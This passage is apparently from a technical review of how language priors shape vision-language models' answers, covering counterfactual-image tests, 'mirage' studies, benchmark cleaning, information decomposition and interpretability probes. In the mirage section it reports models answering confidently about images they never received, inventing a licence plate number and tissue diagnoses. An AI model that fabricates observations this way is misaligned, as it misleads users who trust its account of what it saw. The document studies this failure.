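When the question was about the picture, the models scored between 0.4 and 4.2 points lower if the picture contradicted a familiar colour. Most of the remaining colour errors were near misses, such as answering gold instead of orange. These results are especially striking for LLaVA-NeXT, because the altered colours were unlikely according to that model itself.

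When asked about most strawberries, the models made the opposite error and often answered from the picture. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that the altered pictures distract the models. The models may also have misread the question, since nearly all the visual questions in their training are about the picture shown. Either way, these errors show that models don't always favour what they have learned over what they see.

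Qwen2-VL-7B named 84% of the altered colours correctly, whereas in the leg-counting test its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, counted the legs correctly for only 0.2% of the altered animals. A likely reason for the difference, as in the fork calculation, is that the visual evidence for the colour is stronger. The new colour covers the whole strawberry, which sits alone on a white background, while the fifth leg takes up a small part of the picture and the model has to tell it apart from the other four.

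### Harder questions about ordinary pictures

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that keeps the pictures ordinary and changes the questions. It draws 540 pictures and their original questions from 21 existing datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four new questions for each picture. Three were based on the original question or on simpler questions about the picture. For the fourth, Gemini received only the picture, so that the wording would contain as few clues from earlier text as possible.

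All eleven models scored lowest on this fourth version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 65% on the original questions to 32%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 59% to 27%, and Qwen3.5-397B from 65% to 38%. The 2025 models in the study fell by similar amounts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro dropping from 74% to 36%. Singla and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models rely on the wording of easier questions.

The paper's control experiment makes this doubtful. Six open models answered the questions without the pictures, and none got more than 9% of the original questions right. If the models could get so few answers from the original wording alone, removing its clues can't have lowered their scores much. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored 27 points lower on the fourth version than on the original questions when it had the pictures, but only about 5 points lower without them.

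The new questions are also harder. They were meant to be "extremely challenging", and the fourth version usually asks about something quite different from the original question. Human reviewers corrected 43% of the answers that Gemini supplied for this version. The benchmark therefore shows that models from 2026 still struggle with difficult questions about pictures, but it provides little evidence about whether familiar facts now influence their answers less.

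### From five-legged dogs to missing forks

A model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog and one that reports a fork missing from the picture are both giving the expected answer, but the expectation about the dog is much stronger. Almost every dog in a model's training data has four legs, whereas many tables with knives have no forks. Suppose a model's prior odds are 10,000 to 1 that a dog has four legs, and the picture favours five legs by 100 to 1. The combined odds are still 100 to 1 in favour of four. This would be sensible for ordinary photographs, where an apparent fifth leg is usually a tail or part of another dog.

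If the same model is shown a table, and the evidence in the image is 100 to 1 against a fork, prior odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a fork become 25 to 1 against. The model would get nearly every five-legged dog wrong but would rarely report a fork that isn't there.

A model can correctly report a blue strawberry because the colour is obvious, yet also report a fork that isn't there, because ruling one out requires checking the whole table. Its score on altered colours wouldn't reveal this weakness.

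## Experiments that remove the image

The most direct way to look for a language prior is to remove the image. For example, an experimenter can ask a model what is on the kitchen table without giving it the photograph, then record the probability the model assigns to "fork". This text-only run should give p(y | text), the first term in the formula for the language prior.

When the image is removed, the model gets a question about a photograph it cannot see, which its training rarely prepared it for. Its answer may reflect learned associations, such as forks going with knives on a table, but it also depends on whether the model detects that the picture is missing and whether the prompt allows it to say so. Correct answers are also hard to interpret. Without the picture, a model can be right by luck, from general knowledge, because it has learned patterns in how the test's wrong options are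 written, or because the question was in its training data. Of these, only general knowledge resembles the association between forks and knives.

### Describing pictures that aren't there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, birds, licence plates and floor plans, and sent them to models without any pictures. GPT-5 checked whether each response mentioned the missing picture or expressed uncertainty. If a response did neither, the researchers counted it as a "mirage", meaning that the model had answered as if it had received a picture.

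The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro supplied a complete Texas licence plate number. When asked what tissue was on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The mirage rate depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most of the models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Mentioning an attachment also raised the rate, including in the companies' own chat apps, where mirages were otherwise less common.

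The mirage rate therefore measures whether a model points out that the image is missing, and is little guide to how strong the model's expectations are. A model that gives "kidney" a probability of 0.3, and every other tissue a lower one, can answer "kidney" as confidently as a model that gives it 0.9.

Repeating a question without its image shows which answers a model's prior favors. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose each of five kinds of medical image 200 times, without ever supplying an image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but more answers named a disease, including heart attack and melanoma. Pictures in medical textbooks mostly show disease, so this prior may be reasonable for the training data but poor for patients.

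Later studies found similar rates with other questions and other ways of removing the picture. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models tested with unrelated, blank or noisy pictures. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt) describes a test in which OpenAI deleted the images and its o3 model still answered in 86.7% of cases.

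*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found mirage rates of 45% to 88% in ten models and attributed them to the training objective, which never covers missing or unrelated pictures. Extra training to decline such questions cut the rates to between 3% and 18%. Blank images no longer caused mirages, but wrong pictures from the same field sometimes did, and the models also refused some questions with valid pictures. The results suggest that mirages result at least partly from a tendency to answer whatever the user asks. Reducing that tendency does not necessarily change a model's language priors, since a model trained to answer "there is no picture" may still choose "fork" if it has to pick an answer.

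### Right answers without the picture

Asadi and colleagues also measured how much of their accuracy models keep when the pictures are gone. Their "mirage score" is

accuracy without pictures / accuracy with pictures

Without the images, four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks, three medical and three general. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

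Lucky guesses raise this ratio. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 80% with the pictures and guessed at random without them would keep 50/80 of its accuracy, or 63%, even if it had learned nothing about radiology.

The table shows results, in percent, for two of the models on the three benchmarks for which the researchers published counts. The last column is calculated after subtracting the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 25% on MMMU-Pro (four options per question) and 20% on the other two (five options).

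| Benchmark | Model | With pictures | Without | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |

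Subtracting chance accuracy lowers every figure, but the models still did much better than random guessing. Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without pictures was greater than the accuracy the pictures added. This is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks, according to their own counts. On MicroVQA, for example, it scored 32% without pictures, and the pictures added 37 points.

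Some of the accuracy without images probably comes from familiarity with the benchmarks. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. A benchmark's name contains no medical information, so the model had probably learned something about these specific benchmarks, and may have trained on some of the questions.

Commentators disagree about whether the models or the tests are at fault. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called the study "damning". *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026) responds to social media claims that models bypass vision completely, and argues that the problem is benchmarks that a model can pass by reasoning from text. The results support this second reading, because pictures raised accuracy by 18 to 40 points in every row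 of the table. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images either. However, better benchmarks wouldn't stop models from inventing details such as a licence plate.

### A text model that beat radiologists

For the most widely quoted result in *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 multiple-choice questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it hadn't trained on, the model outscored all the vision-language models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

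This shows that the benchmark's questions contain patterns that lead to the right answer. Similarly, in 2015, networks that weren't given the pictures outscored people who guessed without them. In both cases, the network had been trained on thousands of questions from the same source as the test. The result doesn't show that the vision-language models used these patterns, and they can't have used them fully, since they scored lower than the text model.

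### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. They tested only GPT-5.1, on the three benchmarks in the table, and it was less accurate on all three when it was told about the missing image and asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

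They suggest that when a model is told the picture is missing, it answers cautiously from the obvious clues in the question. When it behaves as if it had a picture, they think it also draws on hidden patterns, such as how a benchmark's questions and answers usually go together. If so, tests that ask a model to guess underestimate how many questions it can answer without the picture.

The difference in accuracy could also come from how the benchmarks were built. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could solve, and MicroVQA used a similar method to remove language shortcuts. Models therefore tend to get the remaining questions wrong when they guess from text, which would lower accuracy most under a prompt that resembles the original filter. The added sentence also asked GPT-5.1 to give its reasons, which may have affected its answers. Asadi and colleagues didn't look inside the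 model, so the idea that it has two ways of working is inferred only from accuracy.

Both prompts remove the same picture from the same question, but they give different estimates of what the model would answer from text alone. The formula for the language prior can use only one of these estimates.

### Removing the questions a model can guess

To compare models on their use of pictures, Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean:

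1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without pictures.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed questions, and remove any further questions it answers correctly.
4. Test all the models, with pictures, on what is left.

They applied it, without the third step, to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each benchmark, leaving 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

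Luck explains a good part of this. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them will be right on 1 − 0.8³ of the questions, or 49%. Given the models' actual scores on MicroVQA without pictures, the procedure would remove 79% of the questions if the models' correct answers were independent. It removed 77%. The correct answers therefore overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict, as we would expect if many of them were lucky or came from clues that only one model had learned.

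After B-Clean, GPT-5.1's accuracy with pictures dropped from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro, from 65.5% to 41.1% on MedXpertQA-MM, and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA. The last score is below the 20% expected from random guessing. This can happen because B-Clean keeps only questions that the models answered wrongly without the picture. If GPT-5.1 can't make out a microscope image and repeats its text-only answer, it will be wrong. B-Clean makes an ordinary benchmark resemble a set of counterfactual images, in which the expected answer is never right. The low score suggests that expectations influenced GPT-5.1 even when it had the picture, but the evidence is weak, since it got 37 questions right and guessing would have got about 48.

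A cleaned score is a poor estimate of a model's visual ability because the procedure removes questions that a model could also have answered from the picture, and adding another model to the comparison changes which questions are removed. Asadi and colleagues recommend the procedure only for ranking the models being compared. After cleaning, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on two benchmarks, but they were only one or two points apart, so the swap could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks.

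### Two ways to answer without a picture

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes two kinds of mirage. With "textual biases", a model may answer directly from the text, completing "a knife and a" with "fork". With "spurious images", it may form false visual content internally, such as a typical table with a fork on it, and answer as if it had received that picture.

The answers alone can't show which of these happened. By the rules of probability,

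p(y | text) = sum over all images of p(image | text) × p(y | text, image)

Suppose one model internally generated a likely picture at random and answered from it, while another answered directly from the text. The two would produce the same distribution of answers over many runs, so a researcher would have to look inside the network to tell them apart.

Ben-Levi and colleagues ran two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a Qwen3-VL model with 32 billion parameters, on questions with and without their pictures. They wanted to know whether a mirage can also happen when the picture is there, so they labelled each response that a model gave with the picture:

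- Mirage-like, if the model gave the same answer without the picture, in similar words. (They counted the words in each response and required a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means identical proportions.)
- Not mirage-like, if the model said without the picture that it was uncertain or couldn't answer.
- Ambiguous in other cases, which they left out.

They also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. Sometimes one wording led to a mirage-like response and another didn't. This gave them pairs with the same picture and almost the same question but different labels.

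They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from a weighted sum of the network's internal values. With the paired data, the probes were right 72% of the time for Ovis and 61% for Qwen3-VL, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier that used only the words of the responses was right 65% of the time for Ovis and 52% for Qwen3-VL, so the internal values added seven to nine percentage points.

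Another type of probe used the difference between the model's internal values with and without the picture. It reached 92% for Ovis and 77% for Qwen3-VL, but this test is close to circular. The researchers labelled a response "not mirage-like" because the model declined to answer without the picture, and the internal values from that run include those for the words of the refusal.

The labels are noisy. If a model outputs "fork" both with and without a photograph of a fork, the response counts as mirage-like even if the model used the photograph.

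The argument for two kinds of mirage rests on differences between benchmarks. In the paired data, probes were most accurate on VQA-RAD (75% for Ovis and 72% for Qwen3-VL) and less so on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA (57–68%). Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that a single probe works less well where both kinds of mirage occur. To see how much the text helps, they calculated

log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | "What is the answer?")

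On average, a question's text multiplied the probability that Ovis gave to the right answer by about 3.3 on MMMU-Pro and about 0.7 on VQA-RAD. The researchers argue that since the text of VQA-RAD questions didn't help, mirages there must come from false visual content. But this measure covers only the right answer. A question's text can also strongly suggest a wrong answer, which a model can then give without any false visual content.

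Sorting the questions by whether a person would need the picture didn't make the probes more accurate, which also counts against a clean division between the two kinds. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two kinds as a hypothesis. They didn't alter the model's internal values to see whether its answers changed, so the probes show only a correlation.

### Dividing information into parts

A text-only score misses cases in which the question and the picture matter only together. Partial information decomposition tries to separate out these cases. It starts from mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing tells us about another. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives us one bit when both answers are equally likely.

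The method divides what the picture and the text reveal about an answer into four parts:

- redundant information, which either input provides by itself;
- image-only information;
- text-only information;
- joint information, which neither input provides without the other. Researchers also call this synergy.

The parts have to satisfy three equations:

information from the image = redundant + image-only

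information from the text = redundant + text-only

information from both = redundant + image-only + text-only + joint

Suppose the question is either "Is the lamp on?" or "Is the lamp off?", and the picture shows a lamp that is either on or off. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Question | Picture | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the lamp on? | Lamp on | Yes |
| Is the lamp on? | Lamp off | No |
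| Is the lamp off? | Lamp on | No |
| Is the lamp off? | Lamp off | Yes |

The question alone doesn't help predict the answer, because "yes" and "no" are equally likely for each question. The picture alone doesn't help either, so each input provides zero bits on its own. None of the parts can be negative, so the first two equations make the redundant, image-only and text-only parts zero. Together, the two inputs determine the answer and provide one bit, all of which is joint information.

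Three equations usually can't determine the four unknown parts, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy, and their choice can change the result completely. Suppose a desk lamp and a floor lamp are on the same switch. The question asks about one of them, and the answer names it and gives its state, such as "the desk lamp is on". The question provides one bit (which lamp), the picture provides one bit (on or off), and together they provide two.

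One definition sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two single-input amounts. In the lamp example, this gives one bit of redundant information, one bit of joint information and no image-only or text-only information. This is odd because the question contains no information about the switch, and the picture contains none about which lamp the user means. Under the other definition, used by Xiu and colleagues, the joint part is the information that the two inputs together provide about the answer, minus the least they could provide in any hypothetical dataset with the same image-answer and text-answer relations. For the two lamps, this gives one bit of image-only information, one bit of text-only information and no redundant or joint information.

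### Two kinds of task and two kinds of model

Xiu and colleagues applied this method to 26 open models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. They used four multiple-choice datasets: MMBench (general questions about pictures), the adversarial version of POPE, Reefknot (relations between objects) and PMC-VQA (medical images). They analysed the models' answers, whether right or wrong, so the results show what those answers depended on.

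One experiment tested what a model would answer from the text alone by replacing the picture with noise at the point where its vectors enter the language model. The noise consisted of random vectors in which each number had the same average and spread as in the image vectors across the dataset, so the model received input on a familiar scale but with no picture in it. The text was removed in the same way to test what the model would answer from the picture alone.

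Joint information made up a large share on MMBench and POPE. On Reefknot and PMC-VQA, its share was much lower and the share of text-only information was higher. Models with more joint information were more accurate on MMBench and POPE, with rank correlations of about 0.75. The correlations were weaker on Reefknot and PMC-VQA (0.36 and 0.43).

POPE's high share is partly due to its format. "Is there a fork?" works like the question about the single lamp. Half of the objects POPE asks about are present and half are absent, so neither the question nor the picture alone suggests "yes" or "no". Redundant and image-only information were small on all four datasets, probably for a similar reason. Even a model that used pictures perfectly would show little image-only information on such tests, so the low figure isn't evidence that models ignore pictures.

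The InternVL and Qwen-VL families had more joint information and less text-only information than Gemma 3 and Cambrian on both kinds of dataset. Bigger models didn't consistently rely more on text. The text-only share on MMBench and POPE fell by 56 percentage points from the 2-billion-parameter to the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5, but rose by 8 points from the small to the middle size of Qwen2-VL.

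To see when models learn to combine the inputs, the researchers repeated the training of LLaVA-1.5 and measured joint and text-only information at four points in each stage. Both stayed low while only the projector was being trained, then rose during instruction tuning, when the language model was trained too. The 7-billion-parameter model gained relatively more joint information, and the 13-billion-parameter model gained more text-only information. The rise in text-only information agrees with Chen and Li's finding that instruction tuning made the training answers more probable even without the picture.

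### Following the information through the layers

In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) measured the four parts at every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. They used six types of questions from GQA, a dataset of questions about everyday photographs, and kept only the questions the models answered correctly. At each layer, they separately averaged the vectors at the picture's positions and those at the question's positions, then estimated how much information about the answer each average contained.

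In LLaVA-1.5, image-only information was highest in the first layers and then declined. Text-only information rose sharply from about layer 19 and made up 82% of the total at the last layer, compared with 6% for image-only. According to the paper's summary, joint information was below 2% of the total, but the average in its table is 1.28 of 22.28 bits, or about 6%.

The 82% does not measure the language prior, because the model still received the picture in this experiment. By the last layer, the vectors at the question's positions have had many chances to take in information from it. Wu and colleagues make the same point, concluding that the network translates visual evidence into its representation of the text and then reasons with the result.

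Wu and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the question's positions to the picture in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6, so the question's vectors could no longer take in the picture directly. If most of the late text-only information had come from the picture by this route, it should have fallen. Instead, it rose from 21.5 to 23.1 bits for questions about how objects relate to each other, and fell by only 3% for questions about an object's attributes. They interpret the rise as the network compensating for the lost route. A simpler reading is that much of this information didn't come from the picture that way, or that the estimates are unreliable.

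There are other reasons to doubt the numbers. The study sets redundant information equal to the smaller of the two single-input amounts, so either the image-only or the text-only part should always be zero, but its table shows both above zero for most types of question. 22 bits is also enough to pick one of about four million equally likely answers, far more than any of these questions has. The paper advises caution about the absolute values and puts more weight on the trends across layers, which were nearly the same in the two models.

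### Defining the parts by direction

*GEOPID* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts geometrically. A model's internal vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the vectors for pictures and text vary mostly along a limited number of directions. GeoPID finds the main directions for each. It classes picture directions that nearly line up with text directions as shared, and those at right angles to the text directions as image-only. It finds text-only directions in the same way. It then measures how much the model's final input vector reveals about the correct answer along each group of directions.

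The method measures joint information using the directions outside the main ones for pictures and text combined. It calculates how much these directions reveal about the answer when each question has its own picture, then subtracts the amount they reveal when the pictures are shuffled among the questions. Both conditions include a picture, so the model never receives a missing or blank one.

Kim and colleagues studied 22 models on 14 benchmarks. They had Claude Opus 5 sort the questions by what a person would need to answer them. The table shows each part as a multiple of the total information about the answer.

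| What the question needs | Shared | Image-only | Text-only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text is enough | 0.18 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 2.24 |
| Text suggests an answer | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.03 | 3.27 |
| Looking at the picture | 0.22 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 3.56 |
| Text and picture together | 0.19 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 3.55 |

The rows differ mostly as expected. Image-only information is highest for questions that require looking at the picture, and joint information is lowest when the text is enough. But the parts in each row add up to between four and six times the total, so they aren't shares of it. The method uses the names of the four parts without the equations that define them, and its "text-only" figure can't be compared with the one in the study of 26 models.

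The image-only directions may still be useful. When Kim and colleagues strengthened the picture's vectors along them, average accuracy rose from 70.3% to 75.4%, but the gains varied widely between models. In a version of the test that used one fixed rule for how much to strengthen the vectors, three ViGoRL models gained between 22 and 45 points on average, while the other 19 models gained about 0.8. The ViGoRL models learned to reason step by step about regions of a picture, so a test that immediately compares the scores of the answer options may have suited them badly to begin with. Accuracy also rose by 3.5 points on questions that could be answered from the text alone, so better use of the picture can't be the whole explanation.

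### How much depends on the method

The two studies that followed information through the layers of LLaVA-1.5 reached nearly opposite results. Xiu and colleagues found that text-only information dropped sharply at the last layer while joint information jumped. Wu and colleagues found that text-only information dominated the last layer and that joint information was small. The studies used different datasets, but they also meant different things by "text-only". Xiu and colleagues used it to describe what the model would answer if noise replaced the picture, while Wu and colleagues used it to describe what the vectors at the question's positions contain after the network has processed the picture. The studies also defined redundancy differently, and in the example of the two lamps, switching definitions changes the text-only part from one bit to zero.

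How the picture is removed also affects the results. GPT-5.1 gave fewer right answers when told in the prompt that the picture was missing. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o did worse on some questions with a badly degraded picture than with none, so a blurred image is not a neutral replacement. An unrelated photograph removes the relevant evidence but adds evidence for something else. Methods that subtract text-only scores while a model writes its answer also have to choose one of these ways of removing the picture.

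Different methods agree more on how models compare than on the amounts they measure. Xiu and colleagues measured joint information by replacing inputs with noise, then separately removed the image and recorded how much each model's accuracy fell. On MMBench and POPE, models with more joint information tended to lose more accuracy, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.74. The correlations were only 0.46 and 0.40 on Reefknot and PMC-VQA, so even the ranking of models on those datasets depends largely on the measure.

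## Tests of whether the model saw what it failed to report

Suppose a model receives a picture of a blue banana and answers that the banana is yellow. The encoder or the projector may have lost the color before it reached the language model, or the language model may have received the color but given more weight to the expectation that bananas are yellow. Both failures produce the same wrong answer, just as a poor picture and one given too little weight produced almost the same probability in the fork calculation. To tell them apart, researchers test the encoder without the language model, measure values inside the network, or ask simpler questions about the same picture.

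### Testing the encoder alone

*NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder without the language model, using the questions from POPE's random version that the full model had answered wrongly. The encoder, CLIP, comes with a matching text encoder, so the test compared CLIP's vector for the picture with its vector for a phrase such as "A photo of a fork" and counted a close match as a "yes". This gave the right answer to 83% of these questions. The paper concludes that the encoder detects the objects and that hallucinations come mainly from the language model's priors.

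Their other scores make this doubtful. The check had a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3%. Assuming recall has its usual meaning here, those figures are consistent with 83% accuracy only if about 82% of the questions were about objects that were present. Most of LLaVA's errors in this set were therefore objects it missed rather than invented, and answering "yes" every time would have scored about 82%. On absent objects, the check was right only about 15% of the time.

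Ren and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare LLaVA's output probabilities with those of its language model given only the text. The divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. It averaged 0.46 for wrong answers and 1.20 for right ones, so the probabilities were closer to the text-only ones when LLaVA answered wrongly. A strong prior would cause this, but so would an encoder that failed to capture the object. The decoding rule they built on this result subtracts the text-only scores.

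### Evidence that encoders fail

Two years earlier, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, had found that CLIP makes this kind of error by itself. They paired each of 1,500 pictures with one correct caption and 27 wrong ones, which GPT-4 wrote by adding absent objects to the correct caption or by removing or changing objects in it. A widely used version of CLIP ranked the correct caption first for 19.0% of the pictures, compared with 3.6% by chance. The test is strict, because a model that preferred the correct caption to each wrong one 94% of the time, independently, would still rank it first for only about 19% of the pictures.

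They then trained CLIP on similar captions, which raised the score of a higher-resolution version from 23.3% to 88.8%, and retrained LLaVA-1.5 with the improved encoder. On yes-or-no questions about pictures with less familiar objects, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 82.6%, partly because the model said "yes" less often. But the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object barely changed, from 58.2% to 56.8%. CLIP ranks captions using one vector for the whole picture, while LLaVA receives a vector for each patch, so the training may not have improved everything LLaVA uses. The same mismatch affects the check in *NoLan*.

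Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, changed the visual input of LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured its average accuracy on POPE. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 73.9% with noisy pictures, 75.1% with pictures shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, and 82.2% with a weaker encoder. A stronger encoder raised it from 84.2% to 86.4%.

Visual quality therefore affects how often the model hallucinates, but that doesn't mean poor vision causes most ordinary errors. Noise weakens the visual evidence, so it would also increase errors in a model whose main problem was a strong language prior. The stronger encoder is a better test of what causes ordinary errors, and it removed only about a seventh of them.

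In another experiment, Xu and colleagues altered pictures slightly until the model's answer changed from right to wrong, then trained the model on these pictures. Accuracy rose to 88.1% with the altered pictures, but only to 84.9% with false captions written by GPT-5.5 instead. They take this as support for a visual cause. However, the training changed the language model and the projector as well as the encoder, so the gain doesn't show which part caused the errors.

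An encoder can also supply the expectation. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) turned pictures of 708 kinds of object grey and trained probes to predict each object's usual colour from the encoder's internal values. They tested the probes only on kinds of object they hadn't been trained on. With DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions, the probes were right for 42% to 48% of the objects, depending on the encoder's size, compared with 14% for always naming the most common colour. The vectors for a grey banana may therefore already contain information pointing to "yellow" before they reach the language model, so the answer "yellow" doesn't always come from an expectation learned from text.

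In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) restricted how much the image vectors could draw on one another and found that the language model could largely make up for the loss. A weakness in the encoder therefore doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

### Reading a provisional answer at each layer

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for the second explanation. It covers ten models with up to 72 billion parameters and uses the Visual CounterFact pictures, 493 for colour and 727 for size.

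The researchers used a method called the logit lens. A model normally converts only the output of its last layer into logits. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the output of an earlier layer, which gives the scores the model would produce if it stopped there:

logit of token t at layer ℓ = LN(h at layer ℓ) · w for token t

Here h is the vector at the last position of the input, LN is the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the vector, and w is the list of output weights for the token.

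For the blue banana, they compared the logits of "blue" and "yellow" at each layer, using the highest-scoring of up to six written forms of each word. The crossover is the first layer at which "blue" moves ahead and stays ahead. If "yellow" leads by two points at layer 10, the two are level at layer 15, and "blue" leads by three at the last layer, the crossover comes after layer 15.

In colour questions, the crossover came on average between 36% and 71% of the way through the network. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2-8B reached it at similar points, 60% and 66%, but the picture's colour ended up ahead in 96% of cases in LLaVA-OneVision, and by a larger margin, compared with 58% in InternVL2-8B. The size results are less reliable. When the researchers asked which object was smaller instead of bigger, the winning answer agreed with the original result only about half the time, which suggests that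 the models were responding to keywords.

A low logit lens score for "blue" at an early layer doesn't mean that the colour is missing, because the layer may represent blue in a form that the final conversion can't decode.

### Successes and failures compared

If the encoder had lost the colour when the model failed, the network's internal vectors for a blue banana and a yellow one should be more alike in those cases than when it succeeded. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran each model on both pictures and measured the distance between the vectors three quarters of the way to the crossover. The table shows results for some of the models. A ratio of 1 means the average distance was the same whether the model answered with the picture's colour or the familiar one.

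| Model | Picture's colour wins (%) | Crossover depth (%) | Distance ratio, successes to failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 96 | 60 | 1.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 91 | 42 | 1.20 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 91 | 52 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 75 | 71 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 96 | 57 | 0.96 |
| InternVL2-8B | 58 | 66 | 0.96 |
| InternVL2-26B | 87 | 37 | 0.99 |

The ratio ranged from 0.81 to 1.20 across the ten models. In six, the difference between successes and failures was not statistically significant. In three of the other four, the distance was larger in the failures, whereas a loss of colour would have made it smaller.

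Probes gave a similar result. They could distinguish the visual attribute just a tenth of the way through the network. Given one example of each kind, they ranked the two correctly at least 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their confidence was about the same whether the model answered correctly or not.

The researchers then compared the seven smaller models. Models with a larger final gap between the two colours' logits tended to have higher success rates (a rank correlation of 0.847), while the distance between the internal vectors was only weakly related to success (0.198). They conclude that the models encode the colour but often fail to use it in their answers.

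The two correlations add little to the argument. Success in this analysis means that the picture's colour has the higher final logit, so a larger average gap goes with more successes almost by definition. A correlation of 0.198 from only seven models is compatible with a true value from about −0.65 to 0.83. The distances also aren't comparable between models. They were 47 times as large in Janus-Pro as in LLaVA-NeXT, which may only mean that Janus-Pro's vectors are longer.

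Comparisons within a model avoid this problem of scale, but they depend on which cases count as failures. InternVL2-8B failed on 43% of the colour pictures when judged by its final logits, but on only about 16% when the researchers scored its generated answers in the steering experiment, before they intervened. For InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT, the colour in the picture ranked between 69th and 559th among candidates for the next token, so these models were about to write something else, perhaps "The". Many of these failures may therefore be pictures that the model would have answered correctly, which would make the failures and successes look more alike than they are.

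It is also unclear what the measurements detected, because the distance reflects any difference between the two pictures, whether or not the network represents it as a colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would better test whether the network represents the colour itself.

### Replacing and steering internal values

To test cause and effect, the researchers used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. They ran a model on the ordinary yellow banana and saved its vectors at one layer. Then they ran it on the blue banana, replaced the vectors at that layer with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers finish. They did this for nine models, with 100 pictures each.

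Replacing the vectors at every position changed the answer from the picture's colour to the familiar one in 60% to 84% of cases. Replacing only the vector at the last position, a common choice in text-only models, did so in at most 1%. Replacing only those at the image positions had nearly the full effect in most of the models, but only 70% of it in Qwen2-VL-7B. Replacing only those at the text positions changed at most 2% of the answers.

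These results show that colour information passes through the image positions at that layer and that the answer depends on it. They don't show that a prior overrides the picture. The saved vectors came from a picture of a yellow banana, so "yellow" is also the answer we would expect from a model that reports what the picture shows. The question was the same in both runs, so replacing its vectors could reveal little about the influence of its words. And all the answers that flipped were correct to begin with, whereas the claim that a prior overrides the picture is about wrong answers.

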